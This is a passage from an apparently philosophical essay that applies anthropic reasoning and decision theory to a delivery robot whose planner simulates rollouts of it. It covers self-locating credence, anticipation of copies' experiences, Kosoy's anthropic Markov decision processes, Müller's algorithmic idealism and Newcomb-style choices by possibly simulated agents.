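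Statisticians have studied similar problems without mentioning observers. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, imagines a forest with one pack of wolves, equally likely to number five or ten. Someone shows you a wolf, which they would have done whatever the pack's size, so the two sizes remain equally likely. If both packs lived in the forest and you spotted a wolf at random, it would be twice as likely to come from the larger pack. By this analogy, it makes sense to weight groups by size when they all exist together, but not when only one of them exists. Since some robot was certain to reach the fork whether or not the planner ran, the analogy supports leaving the coin's probability at 1/2.

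SIA's defenders can reply that the person looking at the wolf would have existed with either pack, whereas the robot is one of the things being counted. Carlsmith thinks of an agent as a particular observer-moment that might never have existed and was more likely to exist in a world with more observer-moments. He accepts that this view is debatable, and it is the main point on which the two sides disagree.

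### Why identical runs might deserve equal credence

Both rules divide credence equally among indistinguishable runs in the same world, which is the principle Elga applied to Dr. Evil. His argument for the principle is a thought experiment about a man called Al. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) goes through the argument in detail.

Al and an exact duplicate go to sleep. Someone tosses a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and both men then wake. Suppose one of them learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga holds that he should be 10% confident in heads, since he has learned nothing that bears on the coin. If so, before he learned this, his credence in heads conditional on its being true should also have been 10%.

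The equal split follows from a calculation. Let a be the man's credence that he is Al, and d his credence that he is the duplicate. If the toss is independent of which man he is, his credence in heads, given the message, is 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9d). This equals 0.1 only if a = d. The same argument works for the robot on the street and any one of its rollouts, so all ten runs get equal credence.

Adlam objects that receiving the message changes the kind of uncertainty. Someone who wakes without a clock is unsure what time it is, but biological processes fixed when they woke, and evidence about those processes can guide their credence. She calls this superficial self-locating uncertainty, because the possibilities belong to different possible worlds. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is pure, because both possibilities belong to the same world and no physical process placed him in one body rather than the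 other. After the message, Al is unsure only about the coin, and the way the coin falls justifies the 10%. Before the message, he is also unsure which man he is. Adlam therefore denies that the 10% applies before the message, and even doubts that the conditional credence is meaningful then.

The objection shows that the equal split doesn't follow from the physics of the coin alone. But accepting it has the serious drawback of breaking the match we normally expect between what an agent believes on a supposition and what it would believe on learning only that the supposition is true. A planner relies on this match whenever it decides in advance how to respond to news.

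A more direct argument also supports near-equal treatment. If none of 1,000 indistinguishable observers is a simulation, each can be certain of not being one. If exactly one is a simulation, it seems that each should still be almost certain. Adlam replies that certainty in the first case requires no view about how to divide credence, because none of the observers is a simulation, but any answer in the second case requires such a view. This makes her position consistent, but it still allows an observer to be 99% confident, without any evidence, of being the one simulation in a thousand.

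### Weighting by detail or by simplicity

In 2006 Neal proposed a rule called full non-indexical conditioning, which tries to avoid giving extra weight to worlds for their number of observers. The agent updates on the fact that someone has exactly its memories and observations, in complete detail, instead of on the fact that "I" have them. Carlsmith gives an example in which God creates one person on heads and two on tails, then uses a separate coin toss for each person to give them experience A or experience B. Someone with experience A exists with probability 1/2 on heads and 3/4 on tails, so a person with experience A should be 2/5 confident in heads. As the number of possible experiences grows, the answer approaches the 1/3 that SIA gives.

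Neal's rule makes the robot's answer depend on camera noise, even though the noise has nothing to do with whether a run is real. If the ten runs are exactly alike at the fork, a run with the robot's evidence exists whichever way the coin lands. The robot's credence in each side of the coin therefore stays at 1/2, and splitting the 1/2 for ten runs equally among them gives a credence of 0.45 that it is in a rollout. If each run has its own random camera noise, the exact pattern the robot sees is almost ten times as likely to occur in at least one run when there are ten. The robot's credence that it is in a rollout then rises to about 0.82.

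The rule also works poorly in a very large universe. Carlsmith points out that if every possible set of observations occurs somewhere, an agent who learns only that someone has made certain observations cannot tell whether those observations are common or rare. Bostrom raised much the same problem for Unification.

Another proposal weights each observer-moment by the length of the shortest computer program that would output its observations. Such a program might generate the whole world and then pick out one observer-moment in it. In a common version, each extra bit of program halves the weight. This can keep totals finite even in an infinite world, because most observer-moments there take very long programs to pick out.

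It also gives identical runs different weights. If picking out a rollout takes five more bits than picking out the robot on the street, each rollout has 1/32 of the street run's weight, and the robot should be about 12% confident that it is in a rollout. If it takes five fewer bits, the robot should be over 99% confident.

There seems to be no way to find out which is right. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and no general method can find the shortest program for a given output. The shortest program may not describe the world and the observer in separate steps. Carlsmith is sympathetic to simplicity as a basis for an agent's most fundamental prior, but the robot can't use a preference for simple worlds to work out how many bits it takes to find one run inside such a world. Until someone can determine that number, the method can support almost any credence at the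 fork.

### Whether any answer is correct

Perhaps the rules disagree because there is no correct answer. Weatherson's objection to indifference, mentioned earlier, gives some support to this view. Adlam goes further, arguing that rationality places no limits on purely self-locating credences, except perhaps that they obey the laws of probability.

She begins by noting that if all ten runs bet that they are rollouts, nine will win. This establishes 90% as the correct credence only if the aim is to maximise the total winnings of all ten. The runs must all bet the same way because they are indistinguishable, but they can still give some wins more weight than others.

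Adlam illustrates the point with five copies of a person who are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The copies spend a year in comas and are fed in proportion to their numbers. Each must then guess its number without being able to feel its weight. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all guess 1, because two copies will be right. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all guess 10, provided the heaviest copy outweighs the two lightest together. Even though the copies know all the facts about their situation, their bets depend on whose winnings they care about.

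The same reasoning applies to observers who won't exist long enough to collect on a bet. Adlam considers "Boltzmann brains", which physicists imagine forming by chance from random motion and vanishing almost immediately. Someone who doesn't care whether such brains win bets can reasonably bet against being one, however many there are. A rollout is similar if it ends when the planner deletes it. A robot that cares only about real parcels can therefore act as if it is certain to be on the street, and a robot that cares equally about all ten runs can act as if it is 90% likely to be in a rollout.

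An obvious reply is that the robot's credences should be as accurate as possible, whatever the robot wants. If every run is confident that it is on the street, nine of them are wrong. Adlam answers that we can't say which credence is most accurate until we decide whose accuracy matters, and that we make that choice ourselves. Counting every run's errors equally seems to me at least a natural choice for an agent that wants to know where it is, though this doesn't show that rationality requires it.

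This view still limits what the robot can believe about the coin. Adlam recommends that agents first settle their credences about what the world is like and then divide each credence among the positions in that world. The robot would keep its credence that the planner ran rollouts at 1/2, and its credence that it is in a rollout could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. That range includes SSA's 0.45 but excludes SIA's 0.82.

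The forum post *Anthropics and Embedded Agency* takes the more radical position that self-locating probabilities are meaningless. It treats the first-person perspective as a starting point that needs no further analysis, so an agent has no reference class and cannot ask how likely it is to be this particular observer. The post therefore rejects the simulation argument. But the robot's question about the actual parcel still makes sense, whatever probability its answer should get.

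If Adlam is right, the argument for yes has a problem between its third and fourth steps, because the robot has to decide how much it cares about each run before it has a probability to use. That probability therefore cannot be the robot's reason for caring about simulated rewards.

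## Whether the agent should expect to have the simulated experiences

The robot's credence that it is in a rollout, however it arrives at that credence, is about a run already under way. Suppose it is 90%. If the robot's runs involve experience at all, it can expect to experience whatever comes next in its current run, so it should be about 90% confident that the next stretch of road will be simulated. This requires no special theory of survival, because each moment of a rollout leads to the next much as it does on a real street.

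Suppose it is a minute before the planner starts, and the robot knows that no rollouts are running yet. It is about to start nine simulations of itself and wonders whether it will find itself on the simulated bridge. It cannot answer this by splitting its credence among the existing runs, because there is only one. It needs a further premise, that the rollouts will be its successors in whatever sense makes their experiences ones that it will have.

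The Dr. Evil story has the same gap. Elga's principle applies only once the duplicate exists, because until then nobody else is in a predicament like Dr. Evil's. Someone could accept everything Elga says and still hold that Dr. Evil was certain to stay on the moon, and that the duplicate is a new man with false memories of yesterday.

### Identity, anticipation and concern

In *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, Weber separates three things that normally go together. Identity is being the same person as someone who exists later. Anticipation is imagining a future experience from the inside, as one that is coming. Prudential concern is the special way people care about their own future, as opposed to their children's or a stranger's.

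A case made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit separates prudential concern about future experiences from anticipation of them. A person divides into two people, who each have the original's whole psychology. On the usual view, the original is identical to neither. But each has everything that ordinary survival provides, so Parfit concluded that the original has reason for prudential concern about both. He never reconciled this conclusion with his thought that anticipation seems to require identity, since a parent can dread a child's being in pain but cannot dread having that pain.

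Weber drops the identity requirement. Suppose the original knows that Lefty will wake in a red room and get a flu shot, and that Righty will do neither. If she imagines waking in a red room and feeling the needle, she is anticipating Lefty's experience, even though she will not be Lefty. On Weber's account, people anticipate an experience when they imagine it from the inside, take it to lie in their future, and take it to be "phenomenally continuous" with what they are experiencing now. Experiences within a waking day are phenomenally continuous because each moment overlaps with the next, like the phases of a long note on a flute. To explain continuity across a night's sleep, Weber borrows a proposal from the philosophers Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne that yesterday's stream of consciousness and today's are continuous if whatever produced them could have filled the gap with one unbroken stream.

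Weber uses two further cases to test whether this kind of continuity matters more than continuity of memory and character. In one, Martians scan a sleeping man and build an atom-for-atom copy of him on Mars. The copy has his psychology, but Weber thinks the man would not fear the copy's torture as his own, and would be right not to. In the other, a brain zap wipes out a man's memories, beliefs and character while his stream of consciousness continues unbroken. Weber thinks he would still dread the torture of the person who comes out. Weber concludes that prudential concern depends on phenomenal continuity. Parfit judged the brain-zap case the other way because he thought psychological continuity is what matters, whatever causes it.

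A rollout resembles the copy on Mars because it starts with the robot's memory and goals while the original carries on elsewhere. On Parfit's view, the robot therefore has as much reason for prudential concern about each rollout as about the street run, at least when they begin. On Weber's view, it seems to have no reason for prudential concern about the rollouts.

Weber's verdict on the copy relies on the assumption that phenomenal continuity requires the same neural architecture to continue, which is hard to apply to software. Engineers can pause a program, move it to another chip and resume it. If the robot's stream survives the move, then copying the program to a second chip while the first keeps running looks more like Parfit's division than like the Martian copy. Asking whether the same machine could have produced one smooth stream doesn't help either. A brain normally produces one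 person's experiences, but a chip can run any number of unrelated programs, and sharing a chip surely doesn't join them into one stream. We could also require one program to pass its state on to the next, but every rollout meets that condition, and it looks a lot like the psychological continuity that Weber rejects. The difference between the two views' answers is therefore much less clear for programs than for people.

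Both views also assume that there are experiences to anticipate. Weber imagines an injection that destroys a man's consciousness but leaves his behaviour and the rest of his psychology intact. Nobody could look forward to tasting the ice cream this successor eats, because the successor won't experience the taste. The man might still want his successor to finish the book he was writing, but anyone else with the same skills would do as well. If neither the delivery robot nor its rollouts have experiences, the robot can take an interest in the rollouts only in this way, as a means to getting something done.

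### When only a report comes back

Suppose the rollouts do have experiences. The planner keeps only their rewards, so the street robot will never remember skidding on the simulated bridge. Weber's brain-zap case suggests that the skid could still have been one of the robot's experiences. In that case, the man who goes in has reason to be afraid, even though the man who comes out remembers nothing of his earlier life. A patient facing a painful procedure under a drug that erases memories has a similar reason to be afraid.

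The missing memory matters more to the robot inside the rollout. When planning ends, the street robot continues from the state it was waiting in, with nine new numbers in its record. Nothing the simulated robot saw or felt reaches the street robot, so the simulated robot cannot expect to wake up on the street. If the planner copied the full log of the rollout into the street robot's memory, the street robot would seem to remember the skid. It would then be psychologically linked to the simulated robot as well as to its own earlier self.

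Weber rejects another condition, proposed by the philosopher David Velleman, that an anticipated experience must bear a causal trace of the act of anticipating it. A rollout could meet this condition, because if the robot pictures a skid before the launch, its copy starts with that picture in memory. But Velleman also held that nobody can anticipate the life of a successor after a division, because the causal chain leads equally to both successors and so doesn't single out either one. With ten runs, the problem would be worse. Weber replies that the content of what a person imagines can single out one successor, as the red room does for Lefty. The robot can't single out a run this way at the fork, where all ten look alike, but it could do so by imagining a bus on the bridge if it knew that only the fourth trial would have one.

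On Weber's account, an agent may therefore anticipate the lives of several successors, one at a time, but the account does not specify how strongly the agent should expect each. The obvious rule is for the agent to divide its expectation equally among them.

### Steering experience by copying oneself

*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) shows that equal shares lead to a strange way of winning the lottery. A conscious program buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and suspends itself before the draw. The draw depends on a quantum event, so under the many-worlds interpretation the ticket wins in some branch. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and then merges them back into one. To merge two copies, it compares them bit by bit, keeps one if they match, and deletes the program if they don't.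 If the ticket loses, the program wakes up as a single copy.

The winning branch has a billionth of the original weight, but multiplying by a trillion copies brings it to 1,000, against roughly 1 for losing. The program should therefore be 99.9% confident that it will wake to find it has won. Outside observers would see it win no more often than anyone else. Yudkowsky considers five responses and finds a problem with each.

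- *Accept the result.* An agent can then use a little computing power to send its future experience wherever it likes, and two agents can send theirs into different branches of reality.
- *Expect to win, then to have lost.* Bostrom suggested that the program should expect to see a win after five seconds and a loss after fifteen. But a program that sees a win after five seconds will almost certainly still have won ten seconds later. By the ordinary rules of probability its chance of having won after fifteen seconds is then about 99.9%, while Bostrom's answer puts it near one in a billion.
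- *Deny that anyone has a personal future.* There are only separate experiences, some of which resemble and cause others. A selfish person would then have no more reason to fear jumping off a cliff than to fear someone else's fall, and Yudkowsky cannot bring himself to believe this.
- *Deny that extra copies add weight.* This is Unification, with the difficulties about very large universes described earlier. It may not even block the trick, because each copy could see a slightly different scene and forget the difference before the merge.
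- *Copy the rule from quantum mechanics.* Quantum branches divide a fixed total between them, and merging adds the parts back together, so temporary copying gains nothing. But nobody knows why a computer should obey a similar rule, since its owner can add processors or switch them off.

The robot's planner deletes its rollouts instead of merging them, which causes a problem even without a lottery. If the robot's future is split equally among the ten runs, it has a 90% chance, each time it starts planning, of ending up in a run that the planner is about to delete. A robot that plans twenty times on one trip would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of experiencing its arrival, although it is certain to arrive. Its memory of surviving every planning session would not be evidence against this, because any robot that arrives has such a memory. The robot might instead be 90% confident that it will be in a rollout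 in a minute, yet certain that it will be on the street in an hour. That repeats the fault in Bostrom's answer, because no rollout ever turns into the street run.

The simplest solution is for the robot to expect the experiences of the street run and none of those in the rollouts. This agrees with Weber's verdict on the copy on Mars and keeps the ordinary rules of probability. But the robot must then treat runs of the same program on the same data differently, and its only reason for doing so is that one of them was already running.

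A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* suggested that anticipation is an evolutionary adaptation that will start to mislead us once minds can be copied and merged. An agent could do without it by using updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses a policy in advance by its consequences, without considering what it will experience next. But many human preferences are about anticipated experience. Someone facing torture in an hour, for example, might wonder whether to make many copies of themselves who will escape it, so that they expect the torture less. The commenter saw no obvious way to translate the fear of torture into preferences that would settle this, and twelve years later knew of no significant progress.

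### Odds that depend on later copying

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a solution to the trilemma that starts from how agents learn. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in a state from the set *S* picks an action from the set *A*, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. In Kosoy's anthropic Markov decision process, each step leads to a collection of states, with one copy of the agent in each. For each action and state, the transition rule *T* : *A* × *S* → Δ(ℕ^*S*) gives the probabilities of the possible headcounts, where a headcount records how many copies end up in each state.

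The agents are a growing population of robots that remember their own histories. Kosoy asks what a robot drawn at random from this population will have seen. If the world makes ten copies of a robot whenever the robot sees a certain light, a random robot will remember seeing it more often than the light's physical frequency would suggest.

In her first example, which involves no choices, a robot can be red or green. A red robot turns green, and a green robot splits into two robots, one red and one green. The population starts with one red robot. The table shows the number of robots whose histories begin red, green, green.

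| Step | Robots | Histories beginning red, green, green | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |

The share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 between steps 2 and 3 because a robot that is green at step 2 splits again and a red one does not. The earlier events have not changed, but a larger share of the robots now descend from one that was green at step 2. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a single probability to each possible beginning of a history, so it cannot match what a random robot remembers at both steps.

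Kosoy first offered this as a case that no ordinary hypothesis could capture, and then corrected herself. The share settles down at about 0.618, as the ratio of the two groups approaches the golden ratio. More generally, suppose that there is only one action, that there are finitely many states, and that a robot's descendants can reach every state from every other. A fixed set of "subjective" transition probabilities then describes the long run:

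P(*t* | *s*) = E(*t* | *s*) η(*t*) / Σ E(*u* | *s*) η(*u*)

Here E(*t* | *s*) is the expected number of copies in state *t* that come from one robot in state *s*, and η(*t*) measures how many descendants a robot in state *t* will eventually have, relative to robots in other states. The sum runs over all states *u*. The formula weights each next state by its future descendants. In the example, it gives a green robot a probability of about 0.618 of being green next.

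Kosoy's second example shows that the difficulty returns when the robots can act. There are two states, red and green, and three actions. Action *a* doubles every red robot and leaves green ones alone. Action *b* doubles every green robot and leaves red ones alone. Action *c* tosses a fair coin for each robot to decide whether it becomes red or green.

Suppose the robots alternate between *c* and *a*. For every two robots that toss the coin, on average one becomes red and one green. Action *a* then copies the red one, so two of the three resulting robots remember the coin landing red. If the robots alternate between *c* and *b* instead, one in three remembers this. The subjective probability of red is therefore 2/3 under the first policy and 1/3 under the second, although the coin is fair and the copying happens after it lands. Kosoy compares this to Newcomb's problem, where the contents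 of the box also match a choice the agent has yet to make.

Kosoy's solution uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. Kosoy attributes the worst case to an opponent called Murphy. In the anthropic version, Murphy picks a step *n* and guesses the robot's policy up to that step. A simulation runs the whole population under the guessed policy until step *n* and draws one robot's history at random. The real robot then receives the observations in that history, one after another. It goes to "Nirvana" and gets the highest reward after step *n*, or earlier if it acts differently from Murphy's guess, so Murphy has to guess correctly to keep the robot's reward low.

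Murphy's guess includes the copying after each coin toss, so the history he draws already has the right bias. If the robots' policy is to copy the red ones, two-thirds of the tosses in a typical drawn history land red. Kosoy says this hypothesis matches what the average robot sees at every step, which no single distribution could do in the example.

Several parts of the solution are unproved. Kosoy assumes that the robots can learn the hypothesis, and infers that at a late enough step their average reward will be close to the best that the hypothesis guarantees. She thinks this is also the best average that any policy could achieve, but says this still needs to be verified. She also thinks that ordinary Bayesian learners would most probably fail in these environments, but has not shown it. The model is also simplified, in that robots never lose memories and each robot's reward depends only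 on its own history.

Kosoy's most relevant claim for the delivery robot is that the same conclusions should hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots in the population. An agent would not have to decide how to count minds, because different counts would be like different frames of reference, and it could be rational in all of them at once. A count taken during planning includes ten runs, some of which may be skidding, while a count taken afterward includes only the street run, which has no skid in its memory. If Kosoy is right, one learning rule does well under both counts. The robot still has no single answer to how strongly it should expect the skid, and on her view it should not look for one. That seems acceptable for an agent that only has to learn and act, but it would do little to reassure an agent that was afraid of the bridge.

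### Müller's alternative to counting

The physicist Markus Müller thinks the question has an answer that does not depend on the number of copies. His *Law without law* (2019) starts from an "observer state", a string of bits that contains everything in an observer's memory and present observations, conscious or not. An observer in state *x* has an objective chance P(*y* | *x*) of being in state *y* next, which is different from a degree of belief. For example, an insect walking towards the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

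Müller proposes that algorithmic probability fixes these chances. In his simplest version, the bit model, a state *x* grows by one bit at a time. The chance of the next bit is the probability that a universal computer, fed random input, would output that bit after outputting *x*. Patterns that a short program can continue are therefore likely to continue. Different universal computers give slightly different numbers, so Müller counts as predictions only results that hold for all of them. The idea resembles the earlier rule that weights observer-moments by program length, but that rule locates an agent within a world, and Müller does not assume one. He proves that the chances often come to match those of some simple, computable process, which the observer can treat as an external world.

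Equal shares give no guidance for an infinite series of copies, which is one reason to look for an alternative. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a series in which each copy differs slightly from the one before, so it is unclear where the copies stop being successors. In his view, the number of copies never matters. If the universe contains 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains in exactly the state of one man on a planet, the man should still expect life on the planet to go on as usual, because that is how the pattern in his memory continues. Asking whether he is "really" one of the brains is meaningless, because he is the state that all of them share.

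Someone watching a simulation can calculate how likely the simulated agent is to see a certain thing next, but on this view the agent's own chance of seeing it, which algorithmic probability fixes, may be different. In *Law without law* Müller calls the simulated figure a "probabilistic zombie" when the two clearly differ. He doesn't mean that the figure lacks consciousness, and in 2024 he changed the name to "changeling". He expects the mismatch when the agent's state is much simpler than the laws of the simulated world together with a description of where the agent is in it, because too many other programs could then continue the state equally well. It can also arise when someone interferes with the simulation. If a programmer adds a giant pink rabbit wearing a spacesuit next to a simulated woman's house, the simulation will show her astonishment. But Müller thinks the woman who was there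 before will probably go on living in a world with no rabbit, and the one who sees it will be an unlikely replacement who may be just as conscious.

Müller also distinguishes closed simulations, which take in nothing from outside after they start except perhaps random bits, from open ones. On his view, running a closed simulation doesn't bring anyone into existence, and switching it off doesn't kill anyone. If the simulated agent is complex enough that her chances of having various experiences match the simulation, they would have matched it even if nobody had run it, because they depend only on mathematical facts about programs. He therefore holds that even a closed simulation of torture is ethically unproblematic, like a war documentary that shows suffering without adding to it. Once information flows in from outside, the programmers' choices affect what the agent is likely to experience,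 and torturing her becomes a real crime. He allows for degrees between open and closed.

A rollout is closed once it starts, but it starts from a log of real streets. The best continuation of that log is presumably the real city, which the planner models only approximately. Where the model is accurate, the robot should expect the same things whether or not it runs any rollouts. Where the model is wrong, the simulated robot becomes a changeling. On this reading of Müller, running rollouts that end in a skid gives the robot no new reason to expect a skid, however many it runs.

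Testing the view would be very hard. Müller points out in the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism* that if doctors scan a dying patient and simulate her, the simulated patient will say that she woke up, whether she is the original patient or a copy with the same memories. He answers that we can have reason to trust a theory if it gets ordinary physics right, and that his is arguably the simplest extension of scientific method to cases like this. But the evidence for ordinary physics includes no experience of being copied, so it fits equally well with any rule for copies that doesn't change predictions about everyday life. The case for Müller's theory therefore rests mostly on its simplicity, which requires giving up the assumption that observers are located in a world.

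The theory also cannot yet represent forgetting, because a state in the bit model can gain bits but never lose them. Müller calls this the erasure problem and is working on a version of the theory that solves it. For now, the theory cannot describe a robot that experiences a rollout and then finds itself back at the fork with no memory of the skid.

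## How to choose when the chooser may be a simulation

Doubt about which run it is in can change which road the robot should pick, whatever it expects to experience. The effect is easiest to calculate in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running one exact simulation of it, and the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the simulation or the original. Choosing one box then gains the original $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, and gives up $1,000 if it is the original. Cooper and colleagues calculate that one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. A CDT agent with this doubt therefore takes one box.

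With these sums, one-boxing is the better choice once the agent's credence that it is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. The argument uses only ordinary causation, since the agent either influences the prediction or takes the boxes, but never both. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories in which an agent chooses something more abstract, such as the output of its decision procedure, and so determines both the prediction and the physical choice.

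On this reasoning, a CDT agent must know how the predictor works before it can choose. Neal accepts this, and thinks people should take one box when the predictor simulates their thoughts and both boxes when it relies on statistics about similar people. To support the second claim, he invents an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. It always fills the opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise never does. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is, say, either 90% or 10%.

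Someone who starts with even odds and sees herself as typical should reason that if she takes one box, most people probably do too, so there is a 90% chance that the million is there. EDT therefore seems to recommend one box. But she cannot affect the prediction, which is about the whole population. Neal hopes this makes the case for taking both boxes clearer. He compares it to a story in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that a woman in that story who enjoys smoking should smoke, because quitting would not protect her. In the impersonal version of the box problem, the predictor has never modelled the chooser, so she cannot be in its simulation, and doubt about where she is gives her no causal reason to take one box.

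### What the simulated chooser wants

The $499,500 figure depends on a simulated chooser wanting the original to have the money. A simulated chooser that wanted money only for itself would gain nothing by filling the box, since the predictor has no further use for it once it has chosen. An agent that cared only about its own winnings, whichever run it turned out to be, would therefore take both boxes, losing nothing if it was in the simulation and gaining $1,000 if it was outside. Neal's reply, mentioned earlier, is that such indifference would be bizarre.

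This reply describes what people are usually like, and a determined egoist could reject it without contradicting themselves. But the argument works even if the agent cares very little about the original. If its credence that it is the simulation is 1/2, the agent should still take one box as long as, as the simulation, it would value a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent.

The designer of a software agent can decide whether it cares about outcomes in simulations. Kovarik and colleagues think it natural for a designer to care only about the real world and to instruct the agent accordingly. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes one box, because its choice in a simulation matters to it only through the effect on the original. The threat against Dr. Evil would not work on it, since it doesn't mind what happens to a duplicate. An agent that wants only the money in its own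 run would take both boxes.

### How the two counting rules change the threshold

Cooper and colleagues also consider a less reliable predictor, which tosses a fair coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box at random without simulating anyone. Its forecast is right 75% of the time. The agent is in the same position as Sleeping Beauty, with one choice on heads and two on tails. Its credence in being the simulation is 1/4 by halfing and 1/3 by thirding.

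With $1,000 in the transparent box, a CDT agent takes one box under either rule. The rules lead to different choices only when the amount in that box, k dollars, is much larger. Cooper and colleagues don't vary k, so the thresholds in this table are new calculations based on their example.

| | CDT with halfing | CDT with thirding | Ex ante comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in being the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 | Not needed |
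| Advantage of one-boxing | $250,000 − 3k/4 | $333,333 − 2k/3 | $500,000 − k |
| Take one box if k is below | $333,333 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. A policy of one-boxing then earns $750,000 on average, and a policy of two-boxing earns $650,000. The thirder takes one box, while the halfer takes both and earns $100,000 less on average, even though it would have preferred a policy of one-boxing before the game began.

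Thirding gives the right threshold because its credences match how often each kind of choice comes up. In 100 rounds, the agent chooses about 150 times, 100 as the original and 50 as a simulation. If it becomes one percentage point more likely to take one box, it does so about 1 extra time as the original, losing k dollars, and 0.5 extra times as a simulation, gaining $500,000. Thirding's credences of 2/3 and 1/3 match this two-to-one ratio. Halfing uses three to one, which gives the original's loss too much weight. This supports thirding only if the agent reasons causally, because an evidential agent already takes the linked choice into account.

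Cooper and colleagues credit the general result to the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who showed in 1997 that if all the linked choices come from exact copies of the agent, every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT plus thirding. Jessica Taylor stated a similar result in the title of a 2016 forum post, "In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy". UDT is updateless decision theory, and SIA here amounts to thirding. A memoryless agent chooses using only its current observation, and a Cartesian agent interacts with its environment only through its actions and observations.

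"Compatible" has a fairly weak meaning here. In this work, a policy is "ratifiable" if a CDT agent, supposing that it follows the policy, finds that no other action would do better now. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 that, for a thirder with exact copies, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no slight shift towards any action would raise its ex ante payoff. The best policy passes this test, but a much worse one may pass too, because the test covers only slight shifts.

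### Predictors and twins that are not exact copies

Most predictors and opponents are not exact copies of the agent, so Cooper and colleagues use a dependence function F to link each dependant's policy to the agent's. If the agent takes an action with probability p, the dependant takes the corresponding action with probability F(p). The agent may be able to treat such a dependant as if it ran a fixed number of independent simulations of the agent and then acted on the results. Thirding would then apply as before.

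This works exactly when F can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients. A predictor that fills the opaque box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing, does not meet this condition. It always fills the box for an agent that decides by tossing a fair coin, and never for one that always takes both boxes. But however many simulations the predictor runs, the coin-tossing agent will sometimes take both boxes in all of them. Its results then match those of the agent that always takes both, so no rule based on the results could always fill the box for the first agent and never for the second.

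The paper's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Her twin Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, then wakes twice and chooses each time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

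Dorothea can get exactly this function by imagining that Theodora simulates her three times on each waking, finds the majority choice, and follows it with probability 5/6. With two wakings, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 1/7 in being the real Dorothea.

If she is herself, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is one of the simulations, her choice affects the majority only when the other two disagree. If she always cooperates, the other two never disagree, so she sees no benefit in cooperating and has a reason to defect. The ratifiable policies are never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. Their expected payoffs are roughly 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, respectively. The 88% policy is the best of these and the 36% policy is the worst, yet a thirder who expected to follow the 36% policy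 would still see nothing to gain from changing her action.

The figure of 1/7 also depends on how Dorothea models her twin. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation on each waking and ignored it, her behaviour would be the same, but Dorothea's credence in being herself would fall to 1/9. Cooper and colleagues prove that the set of ratifiable policies stays the same whichever simulation model the agent uses.

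### Doing without simulations

In a second version of the twins' story, F includes a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. A large number of simulations can still approximate it, as they can any continuous function, and the best policies in the approximate problems converge on the best policies in the real one. Cooper and colleagues also offer a method that needs no simulations, which they call generalised generalised thirding. It gives each dependant a weight ρ, and a response τ(a) for each action a, that together satisfy

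F(π + ε(π′ − π)) = F(π) + ερ[Σ τ(a)π′(a) − F(π)] + o(ε).

Here π is the agent's current policy, π′ is the policy it moves towards, and the small number ε is the size of the move. The last term, o(ε), is negligible because it shrinks faster than ε. As the agent moves towards action a, the dependant moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the rate. The agent's credence in being that dependant is proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times the dependant acts. For an exact copy, the agent can set ρ to 1 and τ(a) to a, which gives ordinary thirding.

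The method works whenever F is differentiable, which rules out jumps and sharp corners. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in that case, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. In the square-root version, Dorothea is also on medication that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, and her best policy is to try to cooperate every time. One valid choice of weights gives her a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora on one of her wakings. With these credences, cooperating looks better by 3 × 0.2 × 5/6 − 2 × 1/6 = 1/6.

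The same method can give a different credence for the 75% predictor without changing the decision. Suppose the agent treats the prediction as a dependant with a weight of 1 that fills the box with probability 3/4 if the agent takes one box and 1/4 if it takes both. Its credence in being the prediction is then 1/2 instead of 1/3, but if it is the prediction, one-boxing adds only $500,000 on average, because the prediction may not follow the choice. The threshold for k is still $500,000. Since both credences lead to the same decision, they look more like weights for making a choice than discoveries about where the agent is.

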